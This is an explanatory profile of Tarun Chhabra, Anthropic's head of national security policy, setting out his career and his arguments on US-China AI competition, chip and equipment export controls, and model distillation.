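# Tarun Chhabra's role and stated views as Anthropic's head of national security policy

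## The post, and how Chhabra came to it

Tarun Chhabra is an American lawyer and former White House official who leads national security policy at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. Before joining in 2025, he spent four years on President Biden's National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and security policy. There he led the development of American policy on selling advanced technology to China. He now argues publicly on Anthropic's behalf for keeping and tightening the restrictions on those sales. The company wants the US government as a customer and has also fought bitterly with it.

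His arguments use a small set of terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training and running one takes compute, the processing power that AI chips in data centers supply. Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods and technology to foreign buyers or require a license for it. The United States applies them to AI chips and to chipmaking equipment ("semiconductor manufacturing equipment" in official texts), meaning the machines, parts and servicing that a factory needs to make semiconductors. Indigenization is China's effort to replace foreign technology with its own. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that the new model copies some of the other's abilities, which gives a developer who is behind a shortcut. The AI stack is the set of layers that deliver AI: chips, data centers,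 models and applications. Diffusion is the spread of a country's AI products and infrastructure to other countries.

The ownership rule is Anthropic's September 2025 ban on serving companies majority-owned by entities headquartered in restricted regions such as China. Chhabra told a Senate subcommittee, in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), that no other frontier AI company had gone so far. A supply-chain risk designation is a US government finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it limits the supplier's use in defense work. These designations are meant to guard against foreign adversaries, according to an open letter to Congress in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon nonetheless applied one to Anthropic in March 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs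 chief to lead AI diplomacy* reports that the company had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

### The career behind the views

Chhabra grew up in Shreveport, Louisiana, the son of immigrants. He called his younger self a "Cold War geek" in *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a long ChinaTalk podcast interview with host Jordan Schneider, recorded on September 4, 2025. After college he spent a year in Moscow. He has degrees from Stanford, Oxford and Harvard Law School. His early government jobs included speechwriter for the secretary of defense and, in his first stint at the NSC, director of strategic planning. The Aspen Security Forum's speaker biography, *Tarun Chhabra*, gives the fullest account of his career.

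His work outside government gives a clearer picture of his views. He directed a project on international order and strategy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and was a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies what new technologies mean for security. Wikipedia's entry *Tarun Chhabra*, in a copy from March 2026, lists his publications from those years: a 2019 Brookings brief on China, democracy and American grand strategy, a co-written 2020 CSET report on how the United States and its allies could deliver "a democratic way of AI", and an essay in *Foreign Affairs* the same month, with two co-authors, on how rivalry with China could inspire progress at home. He was therefore already writing about China as the rival, and an alliance of democracies as the answer, well before ChatGPT existed. He seems to have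 brought these views to Anthropic rather than picked them up there, though the company may have hired him for them.

Chhabra returned to the NSC in 2021 as senior director for technology and national security, and later became deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for the same field. His portfolio covered AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum information science. According to his Aspen Security Forum biography, he led policy on export controls, foreign investment in the United States, American investment in foreign firms, data security, and foreign information and communications technology. As an example of the last, he cited Chinese vehicles, which the administration restricted because of the cybersecurity risk. He also ran the accompanying diplomacy with the other Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), Japan, South Korea, India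 and the EU.

Chhabra explains what he learned in those years most clearly in the ChinaTalk interview, and much of it concerns who takes part in decisions. A government deciding whether to restrict a technology hears from industry, trade officials and the officials who manage relations with Beijing. He argued that unless someone's job is to think about the technology contest itself, that interest loses by default. He saw the same problem abroad. When a control would reduce an ally's market share and expose it to Chinese pressure, the ally's commerce, defense and foreign ministries all have to agree. In his experience, they rarely did unless the White House dealt directly with the office of the president or prime minister. Several allied governments consulted the Biden administration about setting up coordinating offices for this purpose. He also found that allies took a request more seriously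 once an American president had already acted.

Chhabra was proudest of the support from both parties. He credited Matt Pottinger, who worked on China at the NSC in the first Trump administration, with starting the effort in 2018 and 2019, and described his own work as broadening it. On this view, a contest that lasts decades needs a policy that survives a change of president. He acknowledged that the Biden team could have done more and moved faster, a point he later made more harshly in his Senate testimony on behalf of Anthropic.

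Schneider also asked how the administration had imposed so many controls without provoking the kind of rare earth restrictions that China introduced in 2025. Chhabra said officials had agreed internally on the steps they needed to take, while keeping a diplomatic channel open and explaining to Beijing what they were doing and why they were doing it then. China did retaliate by restricting gallium and germanium, but on a smaller scale than it did later. Chhabra's account is plausible, but he was describing his own strategy, and his account doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that Beijing was saving its strongest measures for later.

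### The hire

Anthropic hired Chhabra between January 2025, when the Biden administration ended, and the end of May, apparently without announcing it. The earliest dated report of the hire is Reed Albergotti's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, published by the news site Semafor on May 30, 2025. It doesn't give his title. Neither does The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*, an undated item from about the same time, which says only that Anthropic had "recently hired" him. The first dated source to name him as holding the post seems to be the ChinaTalk interview of September 4.

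News of the hire came out when Albergotti reported that White House officials had complained at a meeting about Anthropic's lobbying and the former Biden staff on its payroll, naming Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly. Albergotti cites one person familiar with the meeting. Anthropic was then lobbying against a federal bill to stop states from regulating AI. Ben Buchanan, a company adviser and another former Biden official, had also opposed a deal to send American chips to the Gulf states. Albergotti doesn't connect Chhabra to either effort, and the only objection to him that appears in the report is that he worked for the Biden administration.

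The Information, citing two sources of its own, also reported that the hires had aggravated officials who worked on AI. It added that in June 2025 Anthropic nearly gave its top government relations job to a Republican, then called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. When the dispute with the Pentagon broke out in 2026, The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown In Trump's War Department?* quoted David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, making the same complaint about Biden's AI staff. Anthropic responded by pointing to Chris Liddell, an official from Trump's first term whom it had just appointed to its board.

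### What the job covers

Much of what the head's job involves can be learned from Anthropic's advertisements for other posts on the team. The most useful is an undated one for a manager to act as the head's partner. The head keeps "external engagements, strategic positioning, and final decision-making". The manager does nearly everything else, including planning, hiring, performance reviews, following up on stalled work, and standing in for the head at internal meetings. The manager also drafts important documents and briefings on the head's behalf, so someone else may have drafted any long, footnoted text that appears under Chhabra's name, although the advertisement doesn't show who drafted any particular one.

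A cyber policy lead reports to the head as well. According to Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead, Cyber*, the lead is the company's main voice on cybersecurity policy with Congress, federal agencies and allied governments. The lead also helps shape Anthropic's own rules on the misuse of its models for hacking and on how it discloses software vulnerabilities, and works with the technical staff who test what the models can do. Candidates need a recent top-secret clearance, and the job pays $295,000 to $345,000.

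A more general advertisement, Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead* (2026), describes the team's purpose as supporting the security and competitiveness of the United States and allied democracies, and "their adoption of AI for defense and intelligence purposes". Anthropic posted it on March 2, 2026, the月 same month as the supply-chain risk designation, so the company was recruiting people to encourage military use of AI just as the Pentagon was shutting it out. A separate sales team is formally responsible for selling to the government. The division cannot be very strict in practice, since The Daily Wire reported that the national security team took part in the negotiations with the Pentagon.

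"Final decision-making" probably means final within the team. When Schneider asked about the ownership rule, Chhabra called it "very much a leadership decision" and referred him to the views of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The advertisements place the team inside a wider policy department. Jack Clark, a co-founder, was head of policy in 2025 and used that title that September in *Questions for the Record* (2025), his answers to a House committee.

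Others at Anthropic have since taken on work close to Chhabra's. James Baker, who ran the Pentagon's long-range strategy office, joined in May 2026 as "strategist-in-residence" to lead analysis of how AI affects American institutions and the competition with China, according to Washington Technology's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026). In August Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became chief global affairs officer. The Next Web reported that his duties include managing relations with the US government, which must overlap with the external engagements that the advertisement reserves for Chhabra. How the two divide the work is not public.

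Chhabra's team is separate from the National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, a panel of outside figures that Anthropic (2025) announced on August 27, 2025. The council's eleven founding members were former senators and former senior officials from defense, intelligence, energy and justice, including Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator from Missouri. New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government* also names David S. Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Richard Fontaine, who leads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The council's task is to suggest valuable government uses of AI, in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, and to help with partnerships and industry standards. It does not run Anthropic's policy or speak for the company. A third body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust,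 holds formal power over Anthropic, and its four trustees elect most of the board. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) focuses on the fact that one of these trustees runs a leading national security think tank.

### One person, two affiliations

Chhabra's title is head of national security policy in the advertisements, ChinaTalk and most biographies, but "Head of National Security" on the cover of the Senate testimony. The longer title is the better description, because the post concerns policy rather than work such as protecting the company's own systems from spies.

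He is also a distinguished visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford, and already held that title when he gave the Senate testimony on December 2, 2025. The testimony lists both titles, with Anthropic first, but it is plainly a company document. It opens by describing Anthropic and its products, and it introduces the company's positions with "we believe", though in many other sentences "we" means the United States. Chhabra uses "I" in places, such as when he offers his recommendations or calls a Chinese cyberattack that Anthropic had detected "a harbinger, not an anomaly", a line that the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* (2025) printed in advance. Those passages are hard to read as private opinion. He also spoke for Anthropic in the ChinaTalk interview, where Schneider introduced him by his company title and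 he answered for the company's decisions.

On February 17, 2026, Chhabra gave written testimony as a Hoover fellow to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on the security side of the economic relationship with China. The biography for the hearing, USCC's *Tarun Chhabra*, has only the Hoover title in its heading and mentions Anthropic in the text below. The 21st Century China Center's *Tarun Chhabra*, a profile at the University of California San Diego, also lists Hoover before Anthropic. The testimony is therefore not a statement of Anthropic's policy, though Chhabra had an interest in the issues he discussed because he was running national security policy at a company with a large stake in them.

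Chhabra probably still holds both positions in December 2026, but the evidence is limited. A second Aspen Security Forum biography, still online in July, gives both titles. There appear to be no reports since then that he has left, and no confirmation from the autumn that he remains.

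## Competition with China: three contests and the case for a large lead

Chhabra divides the competition with China into three contests: building the most capable models, spreading AI products abroad, and putting AI to use at home. A country can win one and still lose another. He described the three contests in the ChinaTalk interview and organized his Senate testimony around them three months later, speaking for Anthropic both times.

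Chhabra puts models first because everything else runs on them. Leading at the frontier takes energy, talent and compute. He told the senators that the United States was ahead and that China was meaningfully behind only in compute, because it could not yet make AI chips at the scale frontier work demands. Distillation helps Chinese developers make up some of the difference.

Winning at diffusion would mean that other countries run American models on American chips in American data centers, with American applications on top. Chhabra warned that American companies should not supply the missing parts of a Chinese AI stack, whether chips for China's data centers abroad or frontier models for Chinese apps. He cited 5G mobile networks as a precedent. By his account, outsiders filled the gaps in Chinese firms' technology until those firms could compete worldwide, and subsidies and coercion then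 crowded out American and allied competitors.

Chhabra thinks Americans could become complacent about their lead in models and lose the contest over adoption. To win it, companies and government agencies have to use AI widely enough to speed up growth and strengthen the armed forces. China is pursuing adoption in robotics as well as software, and its doctrine of "military-civil fusion" channels commercial advances to the military. Wider adoption also requires more compute, so the compute shortage that holds China back at the frontier should slow its adoption too.

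### Energy, talent and factories

Chhabra acknowledged to the senators that China is stronger in electricity generation. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Its reserve margin, the spare capacity a grid keeps above peak demand, is 80 to 100 percent, compared with about 15 percent on American regional grids. China can therefore treat data centers as a way to use surplus power, while American developers may have to wait for a grid connection.

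These numbers somewhat overstate China's advantage. Chhabra wrote that China keeps at least twice the capacity it needs, but that is true only at the top of his range, since a margin of 80 percent means 1.8 times. His source for the 400 gigawatts is a report on record solar and wind construction, and solar and wind farms produce well below their rated capacity on average. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the figure for 2025 was more than 540 gigawatts, about 80 percent of it solar and wind (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). Even after allowing for all this, a wide gap remains.

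On talent, Chhabra said that China produces far more graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the United States, but gave no number. His source is a 2021 study of doctorates by CSET, his former research center. He also said that China is less vulnerable to a disruption in migration because it can draw on its own population, whereas American AI depends heavily on people from abroad, many of them Chinese.

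Manufacturing seems to trouble Chhabra most. He put China's manufacturing and defense base at more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times. If powerful AI makes factories much more productive, the country with more factories gains more, and a lead in models is worth less to a country that can't manufacture what they design. More factories also let a country produce weapons faster in a war, while the United States risks running out of critical munitions within weeks. Chhabra wants American industry to prepare now so that it can leap ahead when better AI arrives. He admitted to Schneider that this is hard to plan, because AI may soon change materials and production methods, and building more of today's factories could be a mistake.

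### Why the lead should be large

The phrase "as large of a lead as possible" comes from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who applied it to technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. In his Senate testimony, Chhabra extended it to AI and the science and manufacturing that AI could transform. He gave most of his reasoning in the ChinaTalk interview, in four steps.

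Chhabra argues that Chinese technology companies can't refuse to help the security services. He told ChinaTalk that industry pushback essentially ended when Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view. In his Senate testimony he relied on statutes instead, chiefly the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which he said can compel companies to share data and cooperate with the military and intelligence services. The law is better evidence, because Ma disappeared in late 2020 after criticizing financial regulators. His case shows the risk of defying the authorities but doesn't involve a company refusing intelligence work. China's big cloud companies provide cloud and cybersecurity services to national security agencies, and Chhabra saw no reason they wouldn't provide AI too.

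China also intends to replace what it buys, an industrial strategy Chhabra summarizes as "buy it until you can make it". Once a Chinese firm can make the product, the foreign seller loses the Chinese market, and once the firm can make it at scale, with subsidies, it competes for the seller's customers elsewhere. He linked this to "dual circulation", a policy he described as making China independent of foreign inputs while the rest of the world comes to depend on Chinese output. He therefore rejects the idea of keeping China "addicted" to American technology, and he challenged Schneider to name a sector where that had worked. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), Beijing wants control of the full AI stack, not just competitive applications.

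Chips fit this pattern less neatly than he suggests. Chan traces China's effort to build its own chip industry back to the 1990s, and in 2014 the government set out to lead every major segment by 2030. Yet China still imported more than $400 billion of semiconductors in 2024, by Chhabra's own figure. The "until you can make it" period can evidently last for decades, and foreign sellers earn a great deal during it. Chan also argues that American restrictions, starting in Trump's first term, accelerated the Chinese effort. Chhabra partly agrees, having told Schneider that depending on America became a bad bet for Beijing once Washington acted against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei.

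Between friendly countries this would be ordinary commercial rivalry. Chhabra's case depends on the further claim that China is planning to fight the United States and to target its troops and critical infrastructure. He gave Schneider no particular evidence for this, but at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on India, China, and the Balance of Power in the Indo-Pacific* (2026), he said that China had already placed malware in networks to prepare for massive disruption. His argument requires only a serious chance of war. Planning alone doesn't establish intent, since every serious military plans for wars its government hopes to avoid, but planting malware goes beyond planning on paper.

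Under a rule known as "n minus 2", a country lets its rival have technology two generations older than its own best. Chhabra argued that this idea caught on only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no great enemy, and that it did not guide CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc. In his view, the United States should abandon the fixed gap if it again faces an adversary that is preparing to fight it.

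These four steps do not fully support Chhabra's case for the largest possible lead. They explain why the United States should stay ahead and avoid arming an adversary, but not why a lead of two generations would be too small. Chhabra accepts that restrictions will also harm ordinary commerce, and says that the more transformative a technology might be, the more risk a government should take to control it. His case therefore depends on his expecting transformative AI within about three years. Someone who expects slower progress could accept all four steps and still be content with a fixed lead.

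### Governments and peoples

In the Senate testimony, Chhabra called the contest over values perhaps the most important part of the competition. By authoritarian AI he means systems that serve state control and surveillance and put the party's interests above individual rights. He pointed to mass surveillance in Xinjiang, social credit systems and the export of such technology. He drew on a 2017 address by John Garnaut, a former adviser to the Australian government, who traced Xi Jinping's ideology back through Mao to Stalin, who described writers as "engineers of the soul". Chhabra warned that AI could do that kind of engineering at scale. He said democratic AI would have transparency, accountability, individual rights and due process built into it. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Pete Ricketts, drew much the same contrast, as MeriTalk reported.

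Evidence supports the contrast's claim about China, but its claim about the United States is more of a hope. Chhabra wrote only that winning would give the United States "the opportunity" to embed these values. Three months later, the Pentagon penalized Anthropic in a dispute that was partly about mass surveillance of Americans, so an American lead doesn't settle how an American government will use the technology.

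He was careful to describe a contest between "systems of government, not peoples". Speaking for Anthropic, he also regretted that well-meaning Chinese entrepreneurs and consumers can't get the best AI, and called them victims of the party's system. They might reply that Anthropic's own restrictions shut them out.

### Whether China is running the same race

Chan questions whether the two countries want the same thing. He told the House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves manufacturing, health care, education and government services, not artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Chinese developers have concentrated on making models cheaper to run, getting people to use them, and building AI into robots and vehicles, partly because they lack compute and capital. Many release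 their models with open weights, which anyone can download, adapt and run. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Chan said the United States would hold the decisive advantage if the competition came down to compute and a race to AGI.

Another witness at the same hearing, Alperovitch (2026), disagreed. In *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, he said that the United States is in a race, and that whoever has the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win. Chan's account is compatible with this, since he noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. He put Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier. Three months later, Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*,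 reported that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed Kimi K3, was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Some Chinese companies are therefore competing at the frontier, whatever the policymakers want.

Chan's evidence does little to weaken Chhabra's four steps, which concern what China could do with powerful AI rather than what its planners hope for. It raises more doubt about his priorities. Both men think adoption and diffusion matter and support export controls, but Chan would put most of the effort into energy, open models and computing for academic research. None of Chhabra's four recommendations to the Senate was to produce American open models. An "American stack" that customers mostly have to pay for is at a disadvantage against models they can download for free.

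### The danger of racing

Developers who fear falling behind may skip tests and safeguards, and the resulting failures could hurt people in both countries. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, that shows this pressure in China. Liu wrote that if he slacked off or deliberately held up a model's training, other companies' models would advance anyway and end his career just the same, so he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race". He was mourning the loss of a craft rather than predicting catastrophe, but in both cases nobody gains by slowing down alone. He added that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, so the prospect of a large American lead seems to be part of why he keeps working.

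Chan proposed that both countries consider common safety protocols and channels for sharing warnings. He argued that Chinese models have weaker safeguards and that someone planning an attack could spread the work across American and Chinese models so that no single company noticed. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper urging the United States not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The paper gives the company's position rather than Chhabra's. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily objected in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) that the company should have been calling for dialogue and cooperation.

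Chhabra doesn't appear to have answered this objection directly. The closest he came was telling Schneider that "we shouldn't try to make this a close race." He was talking about national security, but the remark can serve as a reply, since a developer with a close rival is tempted to cut corners and a large lead gives it time to be careful. This argument has some merit, but it doesn't help much while the lead is only a matter of months, and American companies would keep racing one another however far behind China fell. A Chinese developer that was further behind would also have more reason to hurry.

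### India

India is Chhabra's fullest example of the contest over diffusion. In December 2025 he told the Senate subcommittee that India was pivotal, according to The Sentinel's *United States sees India as key AI partner amid growing China challenge*. Two months later, as a Hoover fellow, he called India the "single most important swing state" in the technology competition with China (Chhabra, 2026, *Testimony of Tarun Chhabra*). He meant that India has not yet committed itself, and that its choices of suppliers, standards and digital infrastructure over the next decade will help determine whose technology the wider Indo-Pacific uses.

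Chhabra acknowledged that India is unlikely to compete in developing frontier models any time soon and that the gap with China is widening. India has one commercial chip factory under construction, compared with more than 40 in China, and imports over 90 percent of its essential semiconductor inputs. Its strength is in applications. It has 1.4 billion people, a fast-growing digital economy and large unmet needs. Whoever works out how to deliver AI diagnostics to 800 million rural Indians, or crop advice to 150 million farmers, could set the pattern for the developing world. Chhabra wants American and Indian companies to become the default suppliers of AI across developing countries, and Anthropic would stand to gain if they did.

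Chhabra would ask India for export controls that keep advanced American technology from reaching China in return for access to it. At the hearing he called this a "sine qua non" of further sharing, and said that rules were not enough without the capacity to enforce them. He also wants the two governments to agree on which technology vendors to trust. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020 and has effectively kept Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G networks, while the United States has restricted Chinese connected vehicles and communications equipment, but the two have mostly acted separately. Chhabra said that a security ban works like a prohibitive tariff. If both countries applied the same bans, they would create a common market of nearly 1.8 billion people and give companies a strong commercial reason to drop Chinese suppliers. He would extend the same treatment to AI vendors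 under the Chinese party's control.

Without such an effort, he told the commissioners, half of India's cars could be Chinese connected vehicles in ten years, and most of its internet-connected devices could run Chinese AI models. As with allied governments, he wants the White House to deal directly with the prime minister's office. The US-India technology initiative he helped create at the NSC worked that way.

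India may not want to side firmly with the United States. Chhabra acknowledged that it will never be a treaty ally, and that some Indians fear Washington will strike a bargain with Beijing and leave them out. Tanvi Madan, an India specialist at Brookings, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Indians disagree about how far and how fast to deepen ties with the United States. Soumya Bhowmick, of the Observer Research Foundation in India, went further and asked Congress to give up "binary assumptions". He said India practices managed interdependence, continuing to trade with China where that helps growth and tightening the rules where the risks are greatest. He said India can reduce its dependence on China, but only over the medium term.

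Cost is the other difficulty. One commissioner noted that 17 of the top 20 open models on Hugging Face were Chinese, and asked what that meant for a country looking for frugal AI. Bhowmick answered that expensive technology doesn't reach the masses in India. Chhabra replied that American firms had dealt with price-sensitive Indian customers before, and that Chinese models carry risks such as political bias and hidden behaviors that someone could trigger later. He thought trust in the vendor mattered more than whether a model was open. He may be right about the risks, but he didn't explain how American companies would match the Chinese models' prices.

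## Controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and access to models

Chhabra told senators in December 2025 that their main takeaway should be that advanced AI chips and the tools to make them were "the single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China caught up. The word "controllable" is important because the US government can do nothing about China's power plants and little about its engineers, but it can decide who buys the chips that American companies design and, with a few allies, who buys the machines that make them.

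He doesn't expect this advantage to last. He told ChinaTalk there was "next to no likelihood" of stopping China's indigenization, and that the real question was what to do in the meantime. He expected hardware to remain an American strength for several years, and AI to reach transformative capabilities within about three. He thought odds of 60 or 70 percent were enough to plan around. If he is right about both, China will be short of chips in the years when they matter most, so a control that only buys time is still worth having. Clark, answering a House committee for Anthropic the same month, said those years were 2026 and 2027.

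This argument rests on the same forecast as the case for a large lead. If transformative AI arrives in the late 2030s, China may have its own chips by then, and the United States will have given up years of sales for little benefit. Chhabra also didn't explain to Schneider why a lead should outlast the shortage. *2028*, Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026, argues that an early lead compounds because labs with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and their models increasingly help to build the next ones.

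### How large the chip gap is

Chhabra testified that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best. He added that companies produced more of the American designs, "likely by two orders of magnitude", or about a hundred times as many. He cited congressional testimony by two Commerce Department officials. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly 400 times as much new compute a year. This estimate is crude because it assumes every chip on each side is as capable as that side's best.

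Later estimates imply a smaller gap in total output. David Feith, who once held the same White House post as Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security, gave newer figures to the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* (2026). He said the leading chips from Nvidia, the dominant American designer, were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, so the gap in quality seems to have grown. But he also cited production estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that already account for quality and imply a ratio of about 100 to 1 at most.

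| Comparison | American compute per unit of Chinese compute |
|---|---|
| Yearly output, multiplying Chhabra's two figures | about 400 |
| US and Huawei output in 2026, adjusted for quality, from Feith | 43 to 111 |
| Nvidia and Huawei output in 2026, from Anthropic | 25 |
| Nvidia and Huawei output in 2027, from Anthropic | 50 |
| Compute that each AI sector could use if Washington tightened its controls, from Anthropic | about 11 |

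The last row is much the smallest because it covers what developers can use, while the others cover what factories produce. Chhabra's figures leave out the chips that China imports legally or through smuggling, the ones its companies stockpiled before new rules took effect, and the capacity they rent abroad. They also count American-designed chips that went to buyers in other countries. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip from 2022, by the end of 2025. The estimate ranged from 290,000 to 1.6 million, but the middle figure would be about a third of all the compute in China. An advantage of eleven to one is still very large, but it depends on enforcement, which a figure of 400 tends to obscure.

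### What Chhabra would restrict

By the time of the hearing, the Trump administration had ruled out selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Chhabra welcomed this and asked the administration to also refuse sales of any company's chips that come close to Blackwell, such as the H200, which is one generation older. He said that if AI kept advancing at its current pace, relaxing the controls would come to look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization.

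It is hard to decide which chips come close, because a weaker chip can still run models well. In September 2025 Clark objected to licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sells specifically to China. Running a model depends heavily on fast memory, which the H20 has. By an estimate Clark cited, it ran models 20 percent better than the H100, which Washington was refusing to let China buy.

Chhabra called chipmaking equipment America's most durable leverage. Buyers can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but a country with a full set of tools can keep making chips for years, and the tools are exceptionally hard to copy. The best-known example is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it, and China can't legally buy it. Chhabra said that without it, China struggles to make advanced chips in quantity.

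The rules on less advanced tools have more gaps. Allied governments restrict less than the United States does, and some restrictions apply only to companies on the Commerce Department's blacklist, the Entity List. Feith told the senators that dozens of factories reportedly making restricted chips for Huawei were obvious candidates for that list. Chhabra therefore wants limits that cover all of China, and allies that match them. He would also cut off components and servicing, which would affect machines that Chinese factories already own. He would stop American factories from buying Chinese tools, because such customers give Chinese toolmakers information and credibility.

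Chhabra blamed the Biden administration, in which he had served, for some of these gaps. He called its agreements on equipment with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan a "watershed", but wrote that they came too slowly and covered too little to prevent stockpiling. He also said the administration had not acted decisively or rapidly enough to keep America's lead in AI. His statement didn't mention that he had coordinated that policy himself. The criticism was also convenient for Anthropic, since the Washington Examiner noted that David Sacks had been attacking the company that autumn while it put out statements aligning itself with Trump's AI policies. Still, the complaint about stockpiling is specific, and Chhabra had made a milder version of it to ChinaTalk before the hearing.

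His third proposal is about remote access to chips. Export controls traditionally apply when a physical item crosses a border, but a Chinese company can rent time on the same chips in a foreign data center. According to Feith, the Biden administration issued a rule against this in its final days, and the Trump administration withdrew it without replacing it. After the Trump administration stopped enforcing a broader Biden rule in May 2025, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently also buy servers full of Blackwell chips. The Commerce Department did not clarify until May 31, 2026 that they needed a license. Anthropic's paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on controlled chips in Southeast Asia.

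Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to close these routes and to consider barring companies headquartered in China from American frontier models altogether.

### The ownership rule and distillation

Anthropic had already imposed such a bar on its own models with the ownership rule, which closed a gap in an older ban on use from inside China. Chhabra gave two reasons for the rule. Chinese companies were setting up subsidiaries in third countries and using American models freely, but were still subject to China's National Intelligence Law. Anthropic also didn't want its models to help Chinese apps win customers abroad. He said the company had put national security ahead of its near-term profit, but he gave the senators no figure for the lost revenue.

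The Commerce Department tried something similar for its own blacklist with the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended restrictions automatically to any foreign company at least half owned by a listed one. Feith said the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

An ownership rule works only against customers who disclose their owners. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that a single account might not stand out.

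Distillation is hard to police because copiers need a model's answers, which companies sell. The White House published a memo on the problem in April 2026, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill. Feith complained that the administration had done nothing beyond naming the offenders. Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that what it calls "distillation attacks" are illegal, which suggests that current law leaves some doubt. It also wants rival labs to get help sharing information about the accounts involved.

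### The H200 decision

Later in the month of the hearing, the administration did what Chhabra had warned against and authorized H200 sales to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a research institute that wants tighter controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

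By then much of the resistance was coming from Beijing. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, and said most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November, Reuters found that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese rather than American officials now decide whether Chinese developers get these chips, which number nearly as many as the middle estimate for all those smuggled into China through 2025.

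American screening of chip exports to China looks weak. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation that found about two dozen approved Chinese firms. One of them, New Matrix, was 17 months old, and its address was an empty office. Corporate records tied two of its main owners to a blacklisted investment firm. The Commerce Department replied that it reviews every application for national security risks and had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026.

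In early December 2026, the rule still allowed H200 sales case by case, although Nvidia had stopped making licensed sales, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

### Whether controls speed China up

Chhabra told Schneider that the race would be much tighter today if China had the chips as well as the talent and the energy. He was responding to the argument that cutting China off from American chips will lead it to build its own sooner, while selling them to China will keep it dependent. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to provoke it.

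These replies show that China pursues self-sufficiency with or without controls, but controls may still add to the effort. Chan, who supports controls, thinks they sped it up. He also told Congress that they "have bought us some time", as the Coalition for a Prosperous America reported. Controls could have done both, and on Chhabra's argument the time gained is worth the faster Chinese effort as long as it comes before transformative AI does.

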